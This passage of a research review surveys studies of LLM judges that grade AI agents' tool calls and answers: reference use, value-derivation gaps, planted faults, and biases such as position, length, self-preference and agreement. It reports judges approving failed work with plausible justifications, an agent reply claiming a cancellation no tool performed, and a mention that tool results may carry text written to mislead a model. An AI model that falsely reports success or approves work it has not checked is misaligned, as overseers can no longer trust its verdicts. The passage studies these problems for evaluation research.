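QwQ-32B performs about as well with a wrong reference as with none, so it seems to ignore a reference that doesn't belong to the request. Gemini performs equally badly with a correct reference and a wrong one, except on easy requests, where the wrong one does less harm. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference it is given.

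The numbers better fit a weaker conclusion, that the presence of a reference changes how Gemini grades, whatever the reference contains. A reference from another record would name mostly different tools, so if Gemini followed it, Gemini would fail almost every plan and alignment would collapse rather than stay near 80% or 90%. The wording of the prompts may also contribute. The prompt without a reference requires the judge to accept any tool that plausibly helps, which the prompt with a reference does not.

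The figures for hard requests are also uncertain. With the correct reference, both judges score about three points lower here than in the main results for the same agent, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the main results are right, the wrong reference did lower both judges' scores on hard requests.

### Reasoning, temperature, rubrics and panels

Several common ways to improve a judge made almost no difference. Verma and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with and without chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, and alignment never changed by more than 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifted alignment by at most 0.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for another. These small effects are not very surprising, because comparing lists of names takes little reasoning. A judge that has to work out what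 an SQL query returns might benefit more.

Prompt format mattered more, though not consistently. When Qwen3-32B graded Llama 3.3 70B with the reference, a rubric defining each of the four scores raised its alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. When QwQ-32B graded SmolLM3-3B, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The rubric also gives the judge the checker's conventions, such as ignoring argument values, so some of the gain could come from better imitation rather than better judgement.

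With the reference, judges agreed with each other only moderately. Two judges gave the same score 79.1% of the time on average, and the mean kappa was 0.42. Kappa ranged from 0.23 for the pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B to 0.61 for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. In those two pairs, about 95% of the disagreements involved a score of 0.5, so the judges mostly differed over partial credit. Without the reference, average agreement rose to 92.6%, largely because all the judges gave scores of 1 so often.

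A panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge. On hard requests without a reference, the panel scored 79.5% and GPT-5.4 alone scored 79.8%. Pooling verdicts helps when judges make different mistakes, but these judges tended to make the same ones. Prometheus 2, a specialist judge trained to grade text against a rubric, scored between 57% and 69%, below the always-1 baseline in almost every condition.

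Verma and colleagues recommend GPT-OSS-20B for pass-or-fail grading, where its alignment rises from 84.0% to 97.0% when they convert its scores to pass or fail. That advice is unsafe because their conversion changes every 0.5 to whichever verdict matches the checker's, so a score of 0.5 always counts as agreement. An evaluator who doesn't have the checker's score can't convert scores this way.

### Correct verdicts counted as errors

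When a judge and the checker disagree, the judge is sometimes right. In the purchase request, for example, the time check and the amount check are independent and can run in either order. QwQ-32B judged this correctly, but its measured alignment fell because the checker disagreed.

Verma and colleagues tested the checker on 120 hard records. For each record, one annotator saw the request, both sets of calls and the checker's four scores, and accepted or rejected each score. The annotators accepted 445 of the 480 scores, or 92.7%:

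| Score | Accepted by the annotator |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 111 of 120 (92.5%) |
| Parameter structure | 99 of 120 (82.5%) |
| Sequence | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |
| Query coverage | 118 of 120 (98.3%) |

In about 16 of the 21 disagreements over parameters, the agent had added arguments that the tool's schema allows but the reference lacks. Adding `nights: 1` to the hotel search would be an example. The checker gives such a call 0.5, so a judge that correctly gives it 1 loses half a point. Under the judges' prompt, optional parameters never reduce the score, although minor extra names can receive 0.5. On tool selection, annotators accepted some reasonable extra calls and some tools that differ from the reference only in name, such as one that "assesses" certain limits where another "validates" them.

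The annotators objected to only three sequence scores, so the study provides little evidence that valid reorderings are common. But they saw each score before judging it, as PluginEval's reviewers did, and no one else checked their judgments.

Extra arguments can't explain much of the judges' measured error, because only 0.83% of the agents' calls had extra arguments and no other structural error. Giving all of those calls full credit changed each judge's alignment by at most 0.09 points. The paper doesn't estimate the effect of reordered calls or equivalent tools. These could matter more, since GPT-5.4 scored 82.0% as an agent on easy requests, behind SmolLM3-3B at 83.5%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to plan worse than a model with three billion parameters, so the checker is probably rejecting some valid alternatives.

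GPT-5.4's verdicts on its own plans fit that reading. As a judge, it gave them sequence scores that averaged 0.17 higher than the checker's, compared with at most 0.01 higher for any other agent's plans. Verma and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-5.4 favours its own work or recognizes valid orders that the checker rejects.

The researchers then compared the judges with the annotators' corrected scores and found GPT-OSS-120B closest, at 79.4%, while QwQ-32B fell from first place to fourth. These results need checking because the reported drops are too large for the number of corrections. The annotators changed 35 of 480 scores, each by at most 1, which can move an average by no more than 7.3 points, but four of the six judges reportedly dropped by more than that, including Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10.2.

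### Wrong values for the right arguments

The largest gap in AgentJudgeBench is that it never tests argument values. The checker compares only argument names, and the prompts tell judges not to assess the values. An agent that searched for hotels in Newark instead of New York, or booked the wrong date, would get 1 on all four scores. PluginEval's audit did cover values, and its reviewers confirmed the judge's verdicts on values less often than its verdicts on missing or spurious calls.

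Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, a separate project at IBM from the Switchcraft work, tested judges on a set in which wrong values are the most common fault. Each of its 1,500 items has a request from BFCL, the correct call and an incorrect call that one of 25 models produced. The incorrect calls contain these errors:

| Error | Items |
|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 650 |
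| Wrong function | 403 |
| Wrong number of calls | 245 |
| Missing optional argument | 78 |
| Missing required argument | 45 |
| Wrong argument type | 43 |
| Unexpected argument | 21 |
| Wrong output format | 15 |

In a typical item, the user's request implies six players and the incorrect call uses five. The judge receives the request, the available tools and the two calls in random order, and must pick the correct call. All six LLMs tested as judges, with 70 to 685 billion parameters, picked the correct call more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

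Picking the better of two calls is easier than deciding whether one call is acceptable, because a judge that would pass both calls separately can still notice that six matches the request better than five. The 80% is therefore weak evidence of how many wrong calls the same judge would accept when shown one call at a time. The labels come from comparison with BFCL's references, so some equivalent calls may also be marked wrong. This is most likely for the 78 calls that only omit an optional argument, since the tool's default may supply the same value.

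The IBM researchers also trained their own scoring models, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, beat all the general LLMs on this test. Its training data was also labeled by comparing calls with a reference and counting every difference as wrong. It may therefore have learned to prefer the reference's conventions as well as correct calls, which would make it worse at checking equivalence.

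### Faults planted on purpose

An evaluator can avoid both human labels and a checker that may be wrong by adding one known fault to a correct run. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did this for a simulated shop's support desk, which handles refunds. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs, and a program created 50 examples of each of six faults, each by making a single change to such a run. The judges received the shop's written procedure but no reference run.

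The table shows how often three judges flagged each kind of run. Two of them use Qwen2.5 14B. One of these reads only the request and the final reply, while the other reads every step and has to check each against the procedure. The third uses Llama 3.1 8B and also reads every step.

| Planted fault | 14B, reply only | 14B, every step | 8B, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool: looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | 34% | 100% | 100% |
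| Invented argument: asks for the policy on a product that doesn't exist | 34% | 100% | 94% |
| Refund without the eligibility check | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops before acting | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 18% | 100% |
| No fault (false rejections) | 33% | 0% | 100% |

The detection rates mean little without the last row. The 8B judge caught nearly every fault because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the correct ones. The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge could not detect them, even though it flagged three-quarters of the wrong refunds.

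Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from, and subtracts the share of correct runs the judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. The difference for the reply-only judge is zero on the first four faults. It is 16 points on invented promises, because the judge also flagged 34% of the same replies without the promise.

The judge that reads every step found all 200 faults in the first four rows and flagged none of the 100 correct runs, though with a sample of that size its true rate of false rejections could be as high as 3.6%. It did much worse at checking the reply, where it missed 41 of 50 invented promises. In one run it approved a reply that claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared in no tool result. Taking the majority of three verdicts didn't help, because for most of the promises the panel missed, none of the three verdicts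 flagged the run.

The errors the judge caught also depended on what it was asked. In a later experiment, the 14B model was again given every step but was asked only whether the reply was right. It still flagged every refund without a check and every wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. Evaluators who want a judge to check calls should ask about them explicitly.

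Planted faults are probably easier to find than an agent's own mistakes. Each planted fault breaks one rule of a short written procedure, and the evidence is usually in the previous step. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests as the agent, and a rule-based checker found 13 failures, all runs that stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same experiment. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded as if the agent had resolved the case, whereas the planted early stops ended with a promise to get back to the customer.

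## When the reference value is missing, cut off or wrong

To check an argument value, a judge needs to know what the value should be. A benchmark can supply a reference call. A judge that screens calls before they run has only the conversation, the earlier tool results and the schema, and developers often truncate long results to save space.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied what happens when the reference value is missing, cut off or wrong. In one example, a user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it in Brisbane. The agent's search returns 8,560 characters of results, and the agent then requests the details of vehicle 657356933, which is the right car. The judge's input includes only the first 1,000 characters of the results, but the ID first appears at character 2,946. All four judges given this input rejected the ID.

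### Five ways to reach a correct value

Ma and colleagues sort argument values by how they relate to the text, and call each way a derivation path. Examples from the hotel search show the difference:

- **Visible:** the value appears in the part of the conversation that the judge sees, such as "New York" in the user's request.
- **History-only:** the value appears in the full history, but in text cut from the judge's input, such as a hotel ID far down a long list.
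- **Format:** the value matches the history after a change of format. The user writes "March 12, 2027" and the agent sends "2027-03-12".
- **Default:** the value equals a default in the schema, such as `nights: 1` when the user never mentioned the length of the stay.
- **No source:** none of these match. A user who wants a hotel near Times Square never names the city, and the agent has to infer it.

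A program matches text to assign each value to the first path that fits. Wrong values have paths too, because an agent can copy the wrong ID from a list. Whether a value is correct depends on the benchmark's reference call.

### The derivation gap in seven judges

The study uses three sets of calls. Ma and colleagues kept 630 requests from FC-RewardBench, the ToolRM test set, and the incorrect call for each one has a wrong value. ComplexFuncBench supplies multi-step travel tasks with long results. FinTrace supplies financial queries, and the researchers made the wrong calls for these themselves by changing one ticker, date or reporting period.

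Two of the seven judges, CLM and Jev, are scoring models that return a probability instead of text. The other five are open LLMs with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and their score is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the value is correct. These scores aren't comparable between judges. On ComplexFuncBench, a cut-off of 0.002 lets Qwen3-8B accept 80% of correct values, while CLM needs a cut-off of 0.631 for the same result. Ma and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold τ for each judge and dataset, at the point where the judge accepts 80% of all correct values. The derivation gap for a path p is

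Gap(p) = A(visible) − A(p)

where A is the share of correct values on a path that the judge accepts at τ. On FC-RewardBench, for example, CLM accepts 84.4% of correct visible values and 52.4% of correct defaults, a gap of about 32 points. The table gives the gap on the most important path in each dataset.

| Judge | Defaults (FC-RewardBench) | Cut history (ComplexFuncBench) | No source (FinTrace) |
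|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.9 | 66.6 | 28.3 |
| Jev | 20.3 | 59.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 76.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 74.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.0 | 57.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.5 | 80.5 | 32.5 |

The middle column is the least surprising, since a judge can't confirm an ID it can't see. The last column may partly reflect sensible caution, because only 45% of the no-source values in FinTrace are correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones.

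In FC-RewardBench, every judge accepts correct default values less often than correct visible ones, by 14 to 51 points. Neither of the explanations above accounts for this gap. The requests have no earlier calls, so nothing is cut off, and the judge's input includes each default in the argument's description. Defaults are also correct about as often as visible values (77% against 75%). The gap is wider for the largest judge than for Qwen3-8B, so a bigger model doesn't necessarily narrow it.

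τ always admits 80% of correct values, so the gap shows which correct values a judge rejects but not whether the judge is strict or lenient overall. An evaluator who applies one cut-off to every argument will still reject far more good calls of some kinds than of others.

### Hiding the source of a correct value

Ma and colleagues tested whether a judge gives an uncertain score when it lacks information, using 257 requests from FC-RewardBench. They moved one argument value from the user's request into the result of an added earlier call, which was a list of eight saved items. The new request identified the right item by an attribute unique to it. The right item came second in the list in one version, where the judge could see it, and last in the other, beyond the 1,000-character cutoff.

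The four judges tested had AUROCs between 0.92 and almost 1.00 when the right item was visible, but between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, when it was hidden. When the wrong value was the first item in the visible part of the list, AUROC was lower still, at 0.27 to 0.40, so a judge usually scored that wrong value above the correct one. This looks like an error of judgement as well as a lack of information, because a careful reader would probably notice that the first item lacks the requested attribute.

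Three of the judges could also read the full history, which restored their AUROC to at least 0.98 on this test. On ComplexFuncBench, the full history cut the gap for history-only values from 57 points to 3 for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 75 to 12 for Qwen3-8B. But it didn't help any of the three with values that have no source in the text, and Qwen3-8B's AUROC on those fell by 0.14. More context helps when the missing text contains the answer, but it may distract a judge that has to infer the answer.

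### A second model that writes the reference

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DeRef (short for "derived reference"), gives the inference to another model:

1. The second model, called the deriver, receives the user's request, every earlier call with its uncut result, and the description of the function. It doesn't see the proposed value.
2. For one argument at a time, it writes what the value should be and where in the context it comes from, in at most three sentences. If the context doesn't determine the value, it writes that instead.
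3. The evaluator inserts this text into the judge's usual shortened input, between the history and the function's description.
4. The judge scores the proposed value as before.

For the rental car, the deriver named vehicle 657356933 and quoted the search result. CLM's score for the ID then rose from 0.40 to 0.75 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.00 to 1.00, and all four judges accepted it.

The researchers compared DeRef with several other ways of giving a judge more evidence. In the simplest, the judge writes its own reference from its shortened input before seeing the proposed value. ProvenanceGuard has a model search the history for passages that the proposed value should come from. RevisEval has a model revise the proposed call, and the judge uses the revised version as its reference. The table shows the AUROC on ComplexFuncBench, where DeRef helped most.

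| Evidence | CLM | Jev | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened input only | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Full history | – | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Judge's own reference | – | – | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| ProvenanceGuard | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| RevisEval | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| DeRef | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

DeRef improved on the shortened input for all four judges on all three datasets, though Qwen3.8-27B gained only 0.01 on FC-RewardBench and 0.03 on FinTrace. RevisEval came close to DeRef throughout. DeRef was clearly better in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and there was no clear difference in the other 4.

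On FC-RewardBench, DeRef raised the share of correct defaults that the judges accept from 51–66% to 73–86%. On the 142 requests where the deriver wrote that the default applied, Ma and colleagues instead added a line that restated the default and listed any related words in the request. This line changed acceptance by at most 6 points. So the judges responded to a sentence stating that the default applies, but failed to draw that conclusion themselves from the same facts.

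### Where the improvement comes from

The deriver is Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched on, so a small judge might gain simply by borrowing a better model's answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same model also did better as a judge when it had a derived reference. Reasoning over the full history of ComplexFuncBench tasks without a reference, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. With a derived reference, the shortened input and no reasoning, it reached 0.95. Changing one part of DeRef at a time lowered that figure:

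| Change to DeRef (ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3.8-27B as judge) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.951 |
| Judge gets only the expected value, without the explanation | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-8B writes the reference | 0.886 |
| Deriver doesn't reason first | 0.882 |
| Deriver reads only the shortened input | 0.855 |

The explanation matters mainly when the reference doesn't contain one clear value. When it does, removing the rest of the text makes little difference, and a program could probably do much of the comparison.

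Hiding the proposed value from the deriver also matters, because a model that sees a wrong value may find a reason for it. On ComplexFuncBench, a deriver that couldn't see the proposed value still gave the same wrong value as the expected one for 1.1% of wrong arguments. This rose to 6.6% when the deriver saw the value, and RevisEval, which always sees it, kept the wrong value in 17.0% of cases. Seeing the value did raise the average AUROC on ComplexFuncBench by 0.03, but it lowered the average on the other two datasets. A deriver that can't see the value is still the better choice for an evaluator worried about false acceptances.

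DeRef closes only part of the gap. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap with cut history fell from 57 to 26 points, still much wider than the 3 points with the full history. On FinTrace, the gap for values without a source barely changed for three of the four judges. If the full history fits in the judge's input, the best choice is to supply it along with a derived reference. With both, Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.96 on ComplexFuncBench.

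Deriving a reference adds a moderate amount of time. On ComplexFuncBench, each one took about 7 seconds on one GPU and can be reused for any number of proposed values for the same argument. Judging directly, with reasoning over the full history, took about 11 seconds per value.

### Putting a wrong value in the reference

A judge that relies on a reference will also rely on a wrong one. Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in derived references with a wrong value for the same argument and left the rest of the text unchanged. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, the judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. AUROC dropped from at least 0.92 to between 0.43 and 0.78.

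In one case, the user asks for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon. The altered reference gives the value as 15:00 and quotes the user's words "5 in the afternoon" as its source. Qwen3.8-27B gave 15:00 a score of 0.99 and 17:00 a score below 0.001, and the other three judges also switched to the wrong time. This example is extreme, as all four judges reversed both verdicts for only 14 of the 749 arguments tested on these two datasets.

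The swap misled the judges less on FinTrace, where AUROC stayed at 0.80 or above. Its wrong values are more obvious, such as another company's ticker, and the judges rejected nearly all of them before the swap. Even there, three of the four judges accepted many fewer correct values once the reference no longer matched them.

A model that writes references can also introduce errors, because it may misread the history or a tool result may contain text written to mislead it. Ma and colleagues recommend storing each derived reference with the judge's score, so that a reviewer can see why the judge accepted a value. They also advise that a person, or a check that doesn't depend on the judge, should approve high-stakes calls.

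### Leniency without a reference

Other studies find that judges without a reference are too generous, which seems to contradict the derivation gap. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* that judges tend to credit wrong answers when they have no reference. In some settings, adding one changed as many as 85% of verdicts, and the changes generally agreed with human labels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good on their own.

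The findings probably differ partly because the judges read different things. A written answer can persuade a judge by being fluent and detailed even when it is wrong, whereas a judge can only look for a vehicle ID elsewhere in the input. Both findings could also be true of one judge, which might accept too many wrong values overall and still reject correct defaults more often than correct visible values.

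*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows where judges are most lenient. Three analysts labeled each of 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. The study compared judges' verdicts with the analysts' consensus and recorded whether each judge could answer the question itself. The table gives Cohen's kappa for two judges.

| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
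|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it answered correctly | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Without a reference, both judges did badly on the questions they couldn't answer, and using their own answers as references helped little. An average over all questions can hide this problem if the judge can answer most of them. The accuracy of a reference mattered more than its source, as references written by GPT-4o worked almost as well as human ones once people had confirmed they were correct. This check is worth doing because 15 of the 40 references that Krumdick and colleagues took from MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test, were wrong or inconsistent.

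In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that a judge grading mathematics or code accepts far fewer convincing wrong answers if it commits to its own solution first. This is the same precaution as hiding the proposed value from a deriver. It should help most when the judge can solve the problem, and Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest it will do little for the hardest cases.

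### Judges that override the reference

In Ma and colleagues' swap test, judges followed a wrong reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on factual questions in *Judging Against the Reference* and found that judges often did not. They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one, then gave 13 judges an answer that matched the new reference. The judges were told to grade against the reference, so they should have accepted that answer.

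There were two main kinds of wrong reference. A random swap replaced the correct answer with the answer to another question, matched only by type, such as one person's name for another's. A plausible swap replaced it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The table shows how often six of the judges accepted the answer that matched the wrong reference, on general-knowledge questions (NQ-Open) and science questions (SciQ).

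| Judge | General, random | General, plausible | Science, random | Science, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% | 32.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 98.4% | 30.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.6% | 96.0% | 14.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

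In one random swap, the reference answer to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Bing Russell. The judge writes in its reasoning that the answer repeats the reference but that the right answer is Shere Khan, and it marks the answer incorrect.

Several results suggest that the judge's own knowledge causes the loss of accuracy. The loss almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues used the judge's own mistaken answer as the new reference. It was larger when the reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

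Prompting helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on random science swaps from 49 to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66 points, although the same instruction helped with plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness is general and that larger models have it too. But in their tests, GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also accepted nearly all the matching answers, but on random science swaps it wrongly accepted about a quarter of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

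### When a judge follows and when it overrides

The results of the two swap tests are consistent if a judge weighs the reference against the answer it would give on its own. It usually follows the reference when it has no confident answer or when the reference is plausible. It tends to override a reference that is absurd and contradicts a confident answer. Most of Lee and colleagues' judges followed plausible swaps and rejected random ones. Ma and colleagues' judges followed wrong values that real models had produced, and more often rejected the cruder ones in FinTrace.

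Krumdick and colleagues found the same pattern. Judges rejected many correct answers when the reference was a correct one edited to contain a mistake, but not when it came from an unrelated question. A subtle error in a reference is therefore more harmful than an obvious one. Verma and colleagues found that Gemini did worse with any reference, which doesn't fit this pattern neatly, but the wording of their prompts may explain it.

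This account is inferred from separate studies, because nobody gave the same judges both tests. The instructions also differed. Lee and colleagues told their judges to grade against the reference, while Ma and colleagues asked whether a value was correct given the user's request. GPT-5's adherence to the reference in Lee and colleagues' test suggests that a strong judge might also follow a wrong derived reference, but Ma and colleagues tested no frontier LLMs as judges.

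When checking tool calls, judges probably follow the reference value more often than they override it, because their training doesn't cover details such as which vehicle ID a search returned or what a hotel charged yesterday. Overriding is more likely for arguments that draw on general knowledge, such as an airport code or the capital of a country. This can help if the reference is wrong, but it does harm if the facts have changed since the judge was trained.

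### A reference that is one of several correct answers

Even an accurate reference can mislead a judge if other answers are also correct. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. In a test with only one acceptable answer, a judge reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. Part of this advantage arose because the correct answers repeated the reference. The evidence of harm is weaker. A judge with a reference summary flagged more correct sentences as errors, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods.

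In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers against references led to 5 false acceptances and 66 false rejections, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 correct answers that the reference-based labels marked wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

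DeRef has the same weakness. Its deriver is asked for one value per argument, so a reference of "New York" could lead a judge to reject "NYC" even where the tool accepts both. How often this would happen can't be estimated from Ma and colleagues' data, because each argument has only one accepted value. Two people checked 100 of the values marked wrong in each of ComplexFuncBench and FinTrace, and found only two in each sample that could also be correct. An evaluator could ask the deriver to list other values the tool would accept, or to describe what any correct value must satisfy. That prompt would need to be tested on calls with more than one right answer.

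## Biases and repeatability of judge verdicts

A judge's verdict can change with irrelevant details, such as which text comes first, which model wrote it, or how the evaluator phrased the question, even when the reference is correct. Zheng and colleagues described several of these biases in 2023 in judges that picked the better of two chatbot answers, and many later studies use the same set-up. In an equivalence check, the judge gives a yes or no verdict on one call or output, so not all of these biases apply.

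### Position

A judge with position bias favours an answer because of its place in the prompt. Evaluators measure this by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge picks the same answer both times, so the first position wins half the comparisons.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges this way on MT-Bench. The share of wins for the answer shown first differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss bias, because a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others scores zero. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) counted changed verdicts instead. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7%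 for the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

An equivalence check has only one candidate, but its prompt still has to order the candidate and the reference, and the possible verdicts. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models rate single texts from 1 to 5, and rotated the list of scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the score in the last position 31.4% of the time and the one in the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the first and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. The bias remained when the scale had only two options.

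These were ratings of writing quality, which are partly a matter of opinion. Comparing two dates leaves less room for bias. But position probably matters more when the right verdict is unclear, for example when it's unclear whether a tool recognizes "NYC". Norman and colleagues found that reversing the order changed 9% of the median judge's verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder benchmark.

### Length

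Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge may treat length itself as a sign of quality. People also tend to favor longer answers; in the MT-Bench comparisons that Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) used for *JudgeSense*, human annotators chose the longer answer about 70% of the time.

Evaluators can separate the effect of length from that of quality by adding filler to answers. Yang and colleagues did this and measured a length bias of 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also included pairs where the longer answer was more complete. Claude handled both kinds of pair well, leaning slightly against padded answers and choosing the complete answer over a shortened one 96% of the time.

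Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because a judge that mostly agrees with people who prefer longer answers should show some correlation, even if it is unbiased. The padding tests are therefore better evidence.

Length bias should rarely affect comparisons of tool-call arguments, which have little room for padding, but it is a bigger risk for final answers. An agent that describes every hotel in New York will probably mention the one in the reference, and a judge may give the agent credit without noticing that it recommended a different one. An evaluator can test for length bias by adding harmless sentences to already-graded answers and having the judge grade them again.

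### Preference for a model's own outputs

Self-preference is a tendency to favour outputs from the judge's own model, or from related models, beyond what their quality justifies. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied it in a setting close to an equivalence check, where the judge gives a yes or no on an objective criterion and a program knows the right answer. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 programming problems, then judged whether each solution passed each of 5,685 tests. The researchers divided each judge's rate of false acceptance on its own code by its rate on code from unrelated models:

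self-preference ratio = false acceptance rate (own) / false acceptance rate (unrelated)

The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5's ratio looks worse than it is, because 97% of its verdicts were right, so it must rarely have passed other models' faulty code. On simpler criteria, such as whether a text contains no commas, no ratio exceeded 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1.

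A high ratio can arise without favouritism, because a model tends to fail on problems it finds hard and is also likely to misjudge answers to those problems, whoever wrote them. Pombal and colleagues partly controlled for this by grouping solutions by difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct control. When the judge's own answer was the worse of two, the study replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave the replacements. Across the earlier experiments that the study repeated, the judge's uncertainty explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.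 *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also found no strong sign that judges favoured their own model families.

For equivalence checks, mistakes shared by the agent and the judge are probably a bigger problem than self-preference. If the agent wrongly assumes that a tool accepts "NYC", a judge built on the same model may assume it too. A reference probably prevents some of these errors, but there is little direct evidence on how much it reduces self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in judges of images and text both with and without references, although a reference usually changed the size of the bias for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

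### The tendency to pass

Agreement bias is a judge's tendency to approve whatever the agent did. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured it on about 1,300 episodes of agents using websites and desktop applications. The judges saw the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, and labelled each episode a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as a pass. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own scoring programs, after correcting errors in one benchmark's programs.

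Every judge was better at accepting successes than at rejecting failures, and some approved most of the failures. In one kind of case, a user asks for the cheapest product of some type, and the agent picks the first search result without sorting by price. The judge accepts this and writes a plausible justification.

Andrade and colleagues' remedy has two steps:

1. The judge sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a successful episode would involve.
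2. The judge then reads the whole episode and grades it with that description in its input.

The table shows sensitivity and specificity for five of the judges, first when they graded directly and then with the two steps.

| Judge | Sensitivity, direct | Sensitivity, two steps | Specificity, direct | Specificity, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 90% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 92% | 40% | 65% |
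| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 88% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 87% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 85% | 78% | 87% |

The two steps caught many more failures but also produced a few more false rejections. Some of those rejections were arguably correct, because the scoring programs also pass an agent that happens to buy the cheapest product without checking. An agent on the shopping and forum sites completed more tasks with feedback from a two-step judge (54%) than with feedback from an ordinary judge (46%) or alone (45%).

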